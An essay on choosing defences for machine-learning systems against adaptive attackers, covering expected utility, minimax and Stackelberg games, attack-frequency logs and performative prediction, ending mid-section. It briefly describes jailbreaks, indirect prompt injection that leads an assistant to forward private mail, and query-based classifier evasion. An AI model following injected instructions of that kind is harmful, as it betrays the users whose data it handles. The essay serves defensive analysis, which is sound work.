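# Choosing a defence for machine-learning systems when attackers adapt: expected-utility rules and their limits

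## The decision: defender, attacker, payoffs and order of moves

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Spam filters were among its early subjects, followed by image classifiers. Much current work concerns language models that can read documents, search the web and send mail. In each case, a defender runs the system and an attacker profits when it fails. The defender has to choose a defence on a limited budget, without knowing for certain who will attack or how.

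In decision theory, the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to give each possible outcome a value, weight the values by their probabilities, and take the option with the best weighted sum. The rule is easy enough to apply to hail or hardware faults, but with attackers the probabilities are harder to estimate. An attacker may study a new defence and change tactics, in which case last year's attack frequencies only show how attackers responded to the old one.

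The defender chooses and runs the protected system, and the attacker profits when it fails. An adaptive attacker chooses the attack after learning something about the defence in use. A static attack existed before the defender chose the defence, such as one from a benchmark of old attacks.

### Kinds of attack and levels of access

In spam evasion, a spammer alters a message so that the filter lets it through. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested this on a naive Bayes filter, which judges a message by the words it contains. They added to each spam message one word that is common in honest mail. The filter's accuracy fell from 88.6 to 76.1 percent, and the share of spam that got through rose from 19 to 50 percent. The share of honest mail it blocked did not change, because the attacker had altered only the spam.

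Altered spam is an adversarial example, an input modified so that a model misclassifies it or makes some other error. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. In another test by Rios Insua and colleagues, a network's accuracy at reading handwritten digits fell from 99 percent to 62 percent on altered copies. That attack required exact knowledge of the network's design and weights, while the spammer who added a single word did not need it.

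Language models brought two further kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the developer's restrictions on a model's outputs. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on in one stream, so text from an untrusted source can pass for an instruction. In the indirect form, a third party plants the instruction in a web page or document that the system later reads. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two attacks by whom the attacker works against, which is the model's designer in a jailbreak and the user in a prompt injection. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also include a direct form of prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, and note that the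 user is often the victim of the indirect form.

Red-teaming means paid or invited attempts, by people or programs, to make a system fail before or during its use. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targeted tasks, on which an attack works. The unit matters because a tester who fails 99 times at one task and succeeds on the hundredth try has a success rate of 1 percent by attempts and 100 percent by tasks.

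The damage an attacker can do depends partly on what the attacker can observe. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the model's parameters and internal states and can compute how a small change in the input would change the output. An attacker with access to scores can submit any input and receives the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. An attacker with access to outputs receives only the final text or label.

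Even an attacker at the lowest of these levels has options. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018) describe an attacker who sends no queries and knows only what sort of data the model learned from. This attacker trains a local model on similar data, prepares attacks against it and tries them on the target. They call this attacker "non-adaptive" and reserve "adaptive" for one who chooses queries to the target. The usage above is broader and includes someone who designs an attack around a published account of a defence, even without sending a query.

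In 2020, Rios Insua and colleagues thought that attackers almost never have full knowledge of a system, except perhaps insiders. This is still a fair description for a model that runs behind a company's interface, but not for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks developed on open-weight models can carry over to closed ones. A defender therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend, because without one it is unclear what it means to say that a defence "works".

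### Utility, expected utility and best reply

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with an example in which two hunters each choose between deer and hare. A hunter who goes for deer gets 2 if the other does the same and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who goes for hare gets 1 whatever the other does. If the other hunter goes for deer with probability 0.8, deer has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and hare has 1. A hunter who chooses between them by tossing a fair coin has an expected utility of 1.3, the average of the two.

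A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest expected utility against what the other player does. Here it is deer, since 1.6 is higher than both 1 and 1.3. If the payoffs stayed the same but the other hunter went for deer with probability 0.3, the expected utility of deer would be only 0.6, and hare would be the best reply.

In security, losses are more natural to count than utilities. Expected loss is the sum of the losses in each case, weighted by probability, and minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is defined as negative loss. Utilities measure each party's preferences on that party's own scale, so in standard game theory one player's 10 cannot be meaningfully compared with another's. Sums of money can be compared, which is one reason to use them where they are available.

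### Indifferent nature and interested opponents

Decision theorists call a situation a game against nature when the other side has no interest in the result. Rain on a camera lens makes road signs harder to read, but it falls just as often whichever classifier the car uses. In a strategic game, the other side has aims. An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign can choose ones that fool the car's particular classifier.

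Early theorists used expected utility for games against nature and minimax or equilibrium reasoning for strategic games, as Aumann and Dreze (2005) recount in *Assessing Strategic Risk*. Later writers came to think that a player could assign probabilities to an opponent's choices, as to anything else, and then maximise expected utility. Aumann and Dreze found a gap in this approach, which concerns how those probabilities are measured. The textbook method uses bets to find a person's probability for an event. It is the number p at which the person is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the event happens and receiving a dollar with a known chance p. Such a bet does not affect what nature does, but a bet on an opponent's choice changes the stakes of the game and so may change that choice.

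Their example is a game in which two players do best by matching moves. One match pays each player 7, the other pays each 1, and failing to match pays nothing. One would expect the players to settle on the match that pays 7. Suppose each player also has a side bet that pays 8 if the other makes the move belonging to the poorer match. The bet does not change either player's best reply, because for any given move by the other player it adds the same amount to both options. But the match that paid each player 1 now pays 9, so it is no longer obvious that they will settle on the 7s, and the bets that were supposed to measure the players' expectations have changed them.

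Aumann and Dreze's solution is to drop the imaginary bets and consider only lotteries over the player's real options and over the outcomes of the game. If a player's preferences among those lotteries satisfy the usual consistency conditions, and if the player prefers whatever does better against every move of the opponent, then some set of utilities and probabilities represents the preferences, so the player is maximising expected utility. They acknowledge the drawback that nobody can observe the preferences directly by offering the player fewer options, since that would change the game.

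The theorem means that facing an intelligent opponent is not in itself a reason for a defender to give up expected utility. It also means that the probabilities are specific to a game and its set of options. If the defender adds a new defence, the old probabilities may no longer apply, even to the defences that were already available.

### Why the order of moves matters

Since 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled a spam filter and a spammer as two players, most researchers in the field have used game theory, which requires them to specify who moves when. With a deployed system, the defender usually moves first by training a model and putting it into service, where it stays unchanged until the defender replaces it. Rios Insua and colleagues observe that the attacker then has time to watch the system and learn about it. The attacker can try many attacks and keep those that work, while the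 defender had to choose once, before any of those attacks had been made.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees that move before replying. The alternative is simultaneous play, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The same payoffs can favour different defences in the two games, so a defender has to decide which game better describes the situation.

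That decision is partly about secrecy. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which an attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and uses them against the real target. Attackers could do better when they matched the defender's choice of a defended or undefended model. The paper therefore models the interaction as a simultaneous game if the defender keeps the choice secret, and as a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader if the defender announces it.

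Attackers can also have partial knowledge of the defence. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), which concerns intruders already inside a computer network, includes an attacker who learns the defender's protections exactly, one who sees nothing, and one who learns only how often the defender has used each protection. The third case matters whenever a defender varies the defence at random. An attacker who watches a building for long enough can learn that a guard checks the north door on two nights out of three, but not which door the guard will check tonight.

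In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan, so the order of moves affects which strategies the attacker has. Suppose there are two defences and two attacks. An attacker who cannot observe the defence has two strategies, one for each attack. An attacker who observes it first has four, because a plan must name an attack for each defence. Two of these plans use the same attack against both defences, and the other two use a different attack against each. The defender can assign probabilities to the four plans and compute expected losses as before. The probability of a given attack will then generally depend on the defence, which cannot be represented by a single list of attack frequencies.

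### Writing the payoff table

A payoff table has a row for each defence and a column for each attack, and each cell holds what the defender loses and what the attacker gains when that defence meets that attack. The simplest version has one defence, which the defender may switch on or leave off, and one attack. Five quantities go into it:

- H, the harm to the defender when an attack gets through;
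- B, the cost of legitimate use that the defence blocks or spoils;
- C, the cost of building and running the defence;
- G, the attacker's gain from a success;
- K, the attacker's cost of trying.

The attack succeeds with probability n when the defence is off and probability m when it is on, where m is no larger than n.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Defence on | Defender loses mH + B + C; attacker gains mG − K | Defender loses B + C; attacker gains 0 |
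| Defence off | Defender loses nH; attacker gains nG − K | Defender loses 0; attacker gains 0 |

If an attack is certain, the defence is worthwhile when (n − m)H is greater than B + C. An attack against a working defence is worthwhile for the attacker when mG is greater than K, regardless of the harm H.

The table also shows why the order of moves matters. When K lies between mG and nG, attacking is worthwhile only while the defence is off. If the attacker can see the defence, switching it on deters the attacker, and the defender loses B + C but suffers no attack. If neither side can see the other's choice, a defender who expects no attack would rather leave the defence off and avoid losing B + C, and an attacker who foresees this will attack.

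*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) presents a model of almost this form for poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with training data or model updates. The attacker's utility is the probability of success minus the cost of attacking. The defender's utility is the reduction in that probability minus the cost of defending, with no term for legitimate use that the defence spoils.

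That omission matters for most deployed systems. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks computed afresh against its current state, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires a lot of computation. They also list limits on the number of queries per user as a defence, but these can hinder honest users who need to make many queries. A defender who leaves B out of the table will tend to choose too much defence.

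The attacker's cost, K, deserves the same care. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping and blurring rather than the optimisation methods of the research literature. Pages that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain, so the study may have missed attacks that took more effort. Still, it suggests that at least some attackers limit their effort, and a payoff table that sets K to zero would predict their behaviour badly.

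The attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost 20 billion dollars a year, while spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in about 200 million worldwide. If anything, this ratio of about 100 to 1 understates the gap, because the losses cover only one country, while the revenues are worldwide and don't subtract the spammers' expenses.

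A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* uses such a game, in which the defender's utility is the model's accuracy under attack and the attacker's is one minus that accuracy. This suits an attacker who only wants the model to be wrong, but it suits a spammer, who wants profit, less well. If victims lost exactly 100 times what the spammer gained from every attack, and all attacks cost the same to carry out, the most profitable attack would still be the most harmful one. But when that ratio varies between attacks, or some attacks cost more to carry out than others, the spammer's order of preference differs from the order of harm. A defender who prepares for the most harmful attack may then be preparing for one that nobody has a reason to make.

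The defender also has to choose whose losses H includes, because the mathematics does not determine this. An injected instruction that makes an assistant forward private mail harms the user, but the company that runs the assistant may bear little of that harm. If the defender means to protect users, H has to include their losses.

### The two-route example

A small example with invented numbers lets us compare rules for choosing a defence. A defender has one unit of protection and faces two routes of attack, A and B. The defender could be the operator of a language-model assistant who can screen either users' messages or the documents the assistant reads, but not both. The defender's losses are as follows.

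| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Cover A | 1 | 6 |
| Cover B | 10 | 1 |

The defender loses 1 from an attack on a covered route, 6 from an attack on B when it is uncovered, and 10 from an attack on A when it is uncovered. The defender's best reply is to cover whichever route the attacker chooses, so neither route is the best one to cover in every case.

The defender may also choose at random, covering A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. The expected loss is then q × 1 + (1 − q) × 10 = 10 − 9q if the attacker attacks A, and q × 6 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + 5q if the attacker attacks B. At q = 0.5, these losses are 5.5 and 3.5. Raising q by 0.1 lowers the expected loss from an attack on A by 0.9 and raises the expected loss from an attack on B by 0.5.

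The table omits the attacker's gains and costs, which a real defender would seldom know precisely. Rules for choosing q differ mainly in what they use in place of that knowledge. Under fixed frequencies, the defender estimates from past records how often each route is attacked, makes the fixed-distribution assumption that these frequencies stay the same whatever defence is in place, and minimises expected loss. Under the minimax rule, the defender chooses the defence whose expected loss is smallest when the attacker picks the most damaging attack. Under the commitment rule, also called the Stackelberg rule, the defender assumes that the attacker will see the defence and make the reply that is best for the attacker, and chooses the defence that gives the defender the best outcome after that reply. Under adversarial risk analysis, the defender models the attacker's decision, puts probabilities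 on its unknown parts, derives the probability of each attack and then minimises expected loss.

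## Checking whether attack frequencies can be treated as fixed

The simplest way to get attack probabilities is to count past attacks. Suppose the defender in the two-route example finds in last year's logs that 80 percent of attacks came by route A and 20 percent by route B. If those shares hold next year, the expected loss per attack is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 for covering A and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 for covering B, so the defender covers A.

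An attacker who sees this and can use either route moves to B, and the loss is 6, three times the prediction. The next set of logs contains only attacks on B, so the defender moves the protection there and expects a loss of 1. The attacker returns to A, and the loss is 10. If this continues, the defender's losses alternate between 6 and 10, an average of 8, even though every count was accurate.

More generally, if a is the share of attacks on A, the expected loss is 6 − 5a from covering A and 1 + 9a from covering B. These are equal when a is 5/14, or about 36 percent, so the defender should cover A if the share is higher and B if it is lower. Choosing at random between them gives an average of the two losses, which under fixed frequencies is never lower than the smaller loss. A defender who relies on counts therefore has no reason to randomise, although randomising can help a great deal against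 an attacker who reacts.

### Four sources of error

In the example, the counts misled the defender because the attack frequencies depended on the defence. Attackers may also react to the defender's risk assessment, if they can read it. Even if attackers never react to the defender, errors can still arise because the attacker may know something the defender doesn't, and because the logs contain only the attacks that somebody noticed.

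Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give two examples of attackers reacting to a risk assessment. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. One attacker chooses the middle one, avoiding the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem too hard. The top two attacks then have a probability of zero. Another attacker is unsure what will work and tries whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. The ranking then comes true, even if the experts produced it with a random number generator.

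A forecast that comes true is weak evidence for the method behind it if attackers could read the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) deals with a more general version of this problem. A predictor can influence the data and still make predictions that no efficient computation can distinguish from the real outcomes, but this does not show that the predictions are valuable.

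Brown and Cox also invented a set of attack records to show how an attacker's private knowledge can reverse the conclusion a defender would draw from a log. The defender sees only the bottom row of this table, while the attackers know that some of them are much more skilled than others.

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
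| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group succeeds more often with B than with A, although the bottom row makes A look about four times as dangerous. A's overall rate is high only because the elite attackers mostly used it. If the defender improves protection against A and both groups move to B, each group's success rate will roughly double, assuming the rates in the table still hold after the move. They may not, because the 91 percent figure comes from only 11 attacks, and elite attackers may have chosen B only when it was easy. Still, the defender could not detect the problem from the pooled log, however many attacks it contained.

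Unnoticed attacks can reverse a decision in the same way. Suppose the defender in the two-route example notices 80 percent of attacks on A but only 10 percent of attacks on B. If the log shows 80 attacks on A and 20 on B, there were really about 100 on A and 200 on B. The true share of A is one third, which is below the break-even point of 36 percent. The defender would lose an average of 4.33 per attack by covering A and 4.0 by covering B, so covering B is slightly better, even though covering A looked much better based on the logged counts. Collecting more logs would not help, because the same detection rates would distort them too.

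All four problems differ from ordinary drift, in which the data change for reasons unrelated to the defender. For example, phishing messages about tax refunds probably become more common before a filing deadline whichever filter is in use. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call this intrinsic drift and distinguish it from performative drift, which a deployed model's predictions cause. They list spam, fraud and malware detection as settings where performative drift occurs. Frequent recounting is a reasonable response to slow intrinsic drift, because next month's data are closer to last month's than to last year's. But if an attacker moves after every recount, recounting produces the alternating losses of 6 and 10.

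### An attacker who investigates first

Brown and Cox's main example involves two targets, A and B. Both sides know that an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which reduces them to 200,000 at either target. The attacker can attack only once and cares only about whether the attack succeeds.

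With no further information, the attacker chooses B. A defender who predicts this protects B heavily and saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives compared with no defence. Lightly protecting both would save 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out for certain beforehand whether an attack on B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it would not, and the attacker tries A instead, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Heavy protection of B still saves 540,000 lives. Light protection of both now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, because it also helps when the attacker turns to A. Light protection of both is now the better choice, even though the targets and the defender's information about them are the same as before.

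Not all research by the attacker has this effect. Suppose research could only move the chance for B to 0.8 or 0.4, and the chance for A to 0.35 or 0.25. B would be the better target whatever the attacker found, so the defender would be right to predict an attack on B and protect it heavily. The defender therefore needs to know whether anything the attacker could learn would change the choice of target.

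Brown and Cox add a case in which the attacker can investigate both targets fully and prefers A if both attacks would work. The attacker then attacks A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.42, and neither with probability 0.28. Brown and Cox describe this as the lowest-risk case for the defender, because it is the only one in which the attacker might give up. That is doubtful on their own numbers, because the attacker gives up only attempts that would have failed. The chance of a successful attack is 0.72, the same as when the attacker can investigate only B, and higher than the 0.6 with no investigation. Full investigation therefore reduces the number of attacks without reducing the defender's losses.

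The attacker in this example never looks at the defence, so the attack frequencies would be the same whichever option the defender chose. The defender's mistake is to set the probability of an attack on B to 1 because B looks best on the defender's information. A defender who considered what the attacker might find out would use 0.6 and 0.4, and minimising expected loss would then give the right answer.

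### The dispute over probabilistic risk analysis

Brown and Cox were criticising probabilistic risk analysis, a method in use at the US Department of Homeland Security. It began with engineered systems such as nuclear reactors, and it estimates the probabilities of the events that lead to a loss. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) expresses terrorism risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times the consequences of success. Cox (2008) had already objected, in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, that the formula leaves out correlations among its terms. An attacker who looks for weak targets creates such a correlation, because attacks become more likely where success is more likely.

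Ezell and colleagues were responding to a National Research Council committee that had reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism. The committee wanted analysts to model terrorists as intelligent opponents who watch American defences and pursue their own aims. The model would then produce the attack probabilities, which the department had been entering as inputs based on expert estimates.

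Ezell and colleagues defend expert estimates by arguing that a probability is always a degree of belief given what someone knows. Analysts can take current defences and terrorists' current aims and abilities as a baseline, and estimate probabilities from there. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating the probability of a natural hazard. They also argue that numbers are clearer than words. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and its writers later turned out to have meant odds ranging from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against.

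They accept that attackers adapt, and say that analysts must reassess the probabilities after any new defensive action. But they think it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a particular defence or changed their plans because of it, so they suggest showing decision makers both the baseline and the revised estimates.

This is a reasonable way to report uncertainty, but it isn't enough for choosing a defence. To compare two defences before installing either, the defender needs the attack probabilities that would follow from each. A baseline describes attacks only under the present defence, and a reassessment after the change comes too late to inform the choice.

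Ezell and Collins (2011) answered the criticism in a *Letter to the Editor*. Brown and Cox (2011) quote several of their objections in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. One was that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations that Ezell and colleagues had already admitted. Another was that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and pointed to the table of elite and ordinary attackers. A third objection was that "toy examples" don't show that a method would scale, and Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

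Ezell and Collins also cited the high standards of a military programme for forecasting political crises, which aimed at 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation that found simple models could come close to those figures by relying on past values of whatever they were predicting, but missed every outbreak and every end of a conflict. A defender who forecasts next month's attacks from last month's counts has the same problem, because the forecasts will be accurate except in months when attackers change what they do.

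Brown and Cox are right that the method can recommend the wrong defence, and that expert estimates don't fix this when the experts lack the information that matters. But their examples are weaker evidence against using attack probabilities in general, because in the two-target case a defender can derive good probabilities by modelling what the attacker might learn. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing a defence that does well across a set of possible probabilities.

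### Attack data as a function of the model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) drops the fixed-distribution assumption by modelling classification as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who can alter an input before the Jury classifies it. The Contestant's payoff is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and altering the input reduces it. A Contestant facing rejection therefore alters the input only if this reduction is less than 2, the difference between the two payoffs. The Jury aims to give each input the label that was correct before any alteration.

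*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple example with a single score. If nobody can manipulate the score, the Jury accepts everyone with 50 or more and makes no mistakes. If people can spend resources to raise their scores, the Jury moves the bar to 52 to keep out those who don't qualify. People with a genuine 50 or 51 must then spend resources to raise their scores too. This is a form of the burden on legitimate use labelled B in the payoff table, and it arises here because the Jury correctly anticipates manipulation.

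In these models the defender has to know the opponent's costs and aims. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start instead from the data. They write θ for the parameters of the deployed model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

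Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z. The fixed-distribution assumption is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. Strategic classification is another special case, in which D(θ) comes from people's best responses to the classifier. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction replaces assumptions about utilities with assumptions about smoothness, which roughly means that a small change in the model leads to a small change in the data. The smoothness assumption often describes attackers poorly, because an attacker may stay with one route until another becomes slightly more profitable and then switch completely.

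A model is stable if, on the data it brings about, it has the lowest expected loss of any model. A defender who retrains on those data therefore gets the same model back. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would bring about.

The two-route example shows how these can differ. Suppose last year's log comes from a period when the defender covered B, and attackers react only in part to a change. If the defender covers A with probability q, the share of attacks on A is 0.8 − 0.4q. The expected loss is then

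(0.8 − 0.4q)(10 − 9q) + (0.2 + 0.4q)(1 + 5q) = 8.2 − 9.8q + 5.6q².

If the defender always covers A, q is 1, the share of attacks on A falls to 40 percent, and the loss is 4.0, twice the loss predicted from the old log. At those shares, covering B would give a loss of 4.6, so a defender who recounts the attacks will keep covering A, and this defence is stable. But the formula gives the lowest loss, about 3.91, at q = 0.875. Leaving A uncovered one time in eight keeps some attackers from moving away from A, where the defender usually stops them.

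A defender who started at this optimum and treated the logged attack frequencies as fixed would switch to covering A all the time. At the optimum, 45 percent of attacks are on A, and if that share stayed the same, the switch would reduce the loss to 3.75. Instead, more attackers would move to B, and the loss would rise to 4.0.

The gap here is small, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that it can be arbitrarily large, and that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In a version of their example with simple numbers, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1. Deploying it makes every data point z equal to 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For a given z, the loss is smallest when θ equals z, so a defender who starts at θ = 1 sees z = 0.75 and retrains to 0.75, then to about 0.56, and so on towards 0. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss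 gives a performative risk of −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 at the start towards its maximum of 0 as retraining converges. Each round of retraining lowers the loss on the latest data but raises it once the data respond to the new model.

Whether repeated retraining settles depends on how strongly the data respond to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues let ε measure how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β how much the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most εβ/γ. They also construct a case in which the data switch abruptly. The model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining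 alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0, like the defender who moved back and forth between A and B, and has the maximum squared loss of 1 each time. A constant prediction of one half would have a squared loss of only 0.25.

Some methods make retraining settle more reliably. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a version that adds a penalty to slow changes between rounds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm with sublinear regret converges to stability. Sublinear regret means that the algorithm's average disadvantage against the best single model in hindsight shrinks towards zero. These results help someone who wants a system that stops changing, but stability alone doesn't guarantee a low loss.

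According to Miller and colleagues, a defender who wants the optimum has to anticipate how attackers will respond, for example by first estimating how the data depend on the model and then minimising loss with that estimate. Finding the optimum can be hard even when the response is known. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding a global optimum in strategic classification is computationally intractable, although Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some simple kinds of manipulation cost.

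The framework of Perdomo and colleagues is also limited for security because it assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Attackers who learn and share tools will break this assumption, since a filter that stopped them in January may receive very different messages if the defender brings it back in June.

### When fixed frequencies are good enough

A defender can estimate attack frequencies by counting past attacks, without modelling how attackers will adapt, if the attackers can't observe the defence, can't switch to another attack, or would gain too little by switching. Any one of these conditions is enough, but it has to hold for the attackers who cause most of the loss.

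Attackers' inability to observe the defence is the hardest reason to rely on for treating attack frequencies as fixed. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a secret classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who never see the classifier and estimate it from examples. Vassilev and colleagues report a figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for evading a classifier, which suggests that attackers may need little access. Attackers can also react without studying the defence at all, by giving up on attacks that fail and repeating those that work.

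Some attacks come from automated programs that can't switch methods and keep sending the same old exploit to every address they find. The frequencies of these attacks may stay much the same whatever any one defender does. It is safer to assume this about a program than about its owner, who can replace the program.

The defender can compare an attacker's gain from switching with the cost of switching. Suppose an attack on A earns the attacker 2 on average when the defender covers A, and an attack on B earns 5 when B is uncovered. If using B costs the attacker 4 per attack, the attacker will stay with A, and the defender's predicted loss of 2.0 will be about right. If a new tool reduces that cost to 2, the attacker will move to B. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a link to malware makes a spam message easier to detect, but removing the link defeats the purpose of sending it. They tested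 their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what each change would cost the spammer. The method did better than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the model had large errors, which suggests that rough estimates of attackers' costs can help a defender.

A defender can also work out how much switching would change the decision. In the two-route example, A remains the better single route to cover until its share of attacks falls from 80 to about 36 percent, which would require more than half of those attacking A to leave. The predicted loss is much more sensitive to switching, rising by 0.5 for every ten percentage points that move to B. A defender might therefore rely on the log to choose between A and B, but not to set a budget.

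Some signs in the logs suggest that attackers are reacting:

- attacks on a route fall soon after the defender covers it, while attacks on another route rise;
- changes in the attacks follow the defender's release dates more closely than the calendar;
- a few accounts send many slightly different versions of the same input, as someone testing a filter would;
- recorded attacks fall, but complaints, refunds or other losses do not.

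The last of these may also mean that the defender has stopped noticing attacks that still succeed.

The model's error rate is a poor guide to performative drift. A standard drift detector that raises an alarm when errors increase missed performative drift in every scenario Gower-Winter and colleagues tested, because the feedback did not raise the error rate. Another standard detector, which monitors the inputs, worked well when they paired it with a model that caused performative drift, but it cannot distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift.

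Their own method is an experiment in which the system ignores its model for a fixed period and assigns labels to regions of the input space in a checkerboard pattern, then swaps the labels and repeats. If the number of cases in a region changes with the label it receives, the predictions are influencing the data. When predictions drove similar cases away, as a filter may drive away spam, the method detected a moderate effect in half of the runs and a strong one in nearly all. It also raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs with no effect. It failed entirely on a credit card dataset in which only 0.172 percent of cases belonged to the rarer class, and attacks are often about that rare. All the feedback in these tests was simulated. Using the method on a live system would mean deliberately letting some attacks through and blocking some honest users.

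A less costly experiment is to introduce a new defence for a random part of the traffic and track where attacks go, both in that part and in the rest. An experiment like this is worth running even when the logs look steady. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that once a model and its data had settled into a stable state, there was no drift left to detect. Attack frequencies that have not changed for a year may mean that attackers cannot adapt, or that they have already adapted to the current defence and will adapt again when it changes.

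## Choosing a defence for the worst attack

A defender who doesn't trust last year's attack frequencies can use the minimax rule, which compares defences only by their expected loss from the most damaging attack. In the two-route example, that loss is 6 for always covering A and 10 for always covering B. If these were the only two options, the defender would cover A.

Choosing at random does better. If the defender covers A with probability q, the expected loss is 10 − 9q from an attack on A and 1 + 5q from an attack on B. Raising q reduces the loss from an attack on A but increases the loss from an attack on B, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 9/14, or about 64 percent. The expected loss is then 59/14, or about 4.21, whichever one is attacked.

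Suppose instead that the attacker had to announce the odds first, attacking A with probability a. The defender would cover whichever route gave the smaller loss, which is 6 − 5a for covering A and 1 + 9a for covering B. The attacker would therefore choose the a that makes this smaller loss as large as possible. That is the break-even share, a = 5/14, where the loss is again 59/14.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the two calculations agree in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. If L(q, a) is the defender's expected loss, then

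min over q of max over a of L(q, a) = max over a of min over q of L(q, a).

This shared number is called the value of the game. The equality can fail if the players cannot randomise. In the example, a defender who must choose a route first loses 6, while one who sees the attacker's route first loses only 1. When both sides can randomise, the expected loss is the same whichever side announces its odds first.

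For larger tables, a computer is needed to solve a standard linear programme. It finds the smallest number v, and a probability for each defence, such that the expected loss against every attack is at most v. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies this method to image classifiers by listing leading attacks and defences and solving the resulting zero-sum game. The guarantee covers only the listed attacks. If attackers in the two-route example found a third route that caused a loss of 9 whichever route the defender covered, the minimax loss would rise from 4.21 to 9.

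The defender's average loss is at most 4.21 even if the attacker is irrational or has aims other than harming the defender, and it may be lower against such an attacker. Individual losses can still be higher. An attack on A causes a loss of 10 with probability 5/14, whereas a defender who always covered A would never lose more than 6. If a single loss of 10 would put the defender out of business, the table should give that loss a higher number.

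### When randomising helps

A defender with a fixed belief about the attacker, whether or not it comes from counts, never strictly gains by randomising. This holds even when the defender believes that 5/14 of attacks target A, because both options then have an expected loss of 4.21, and so does any mixture of them.

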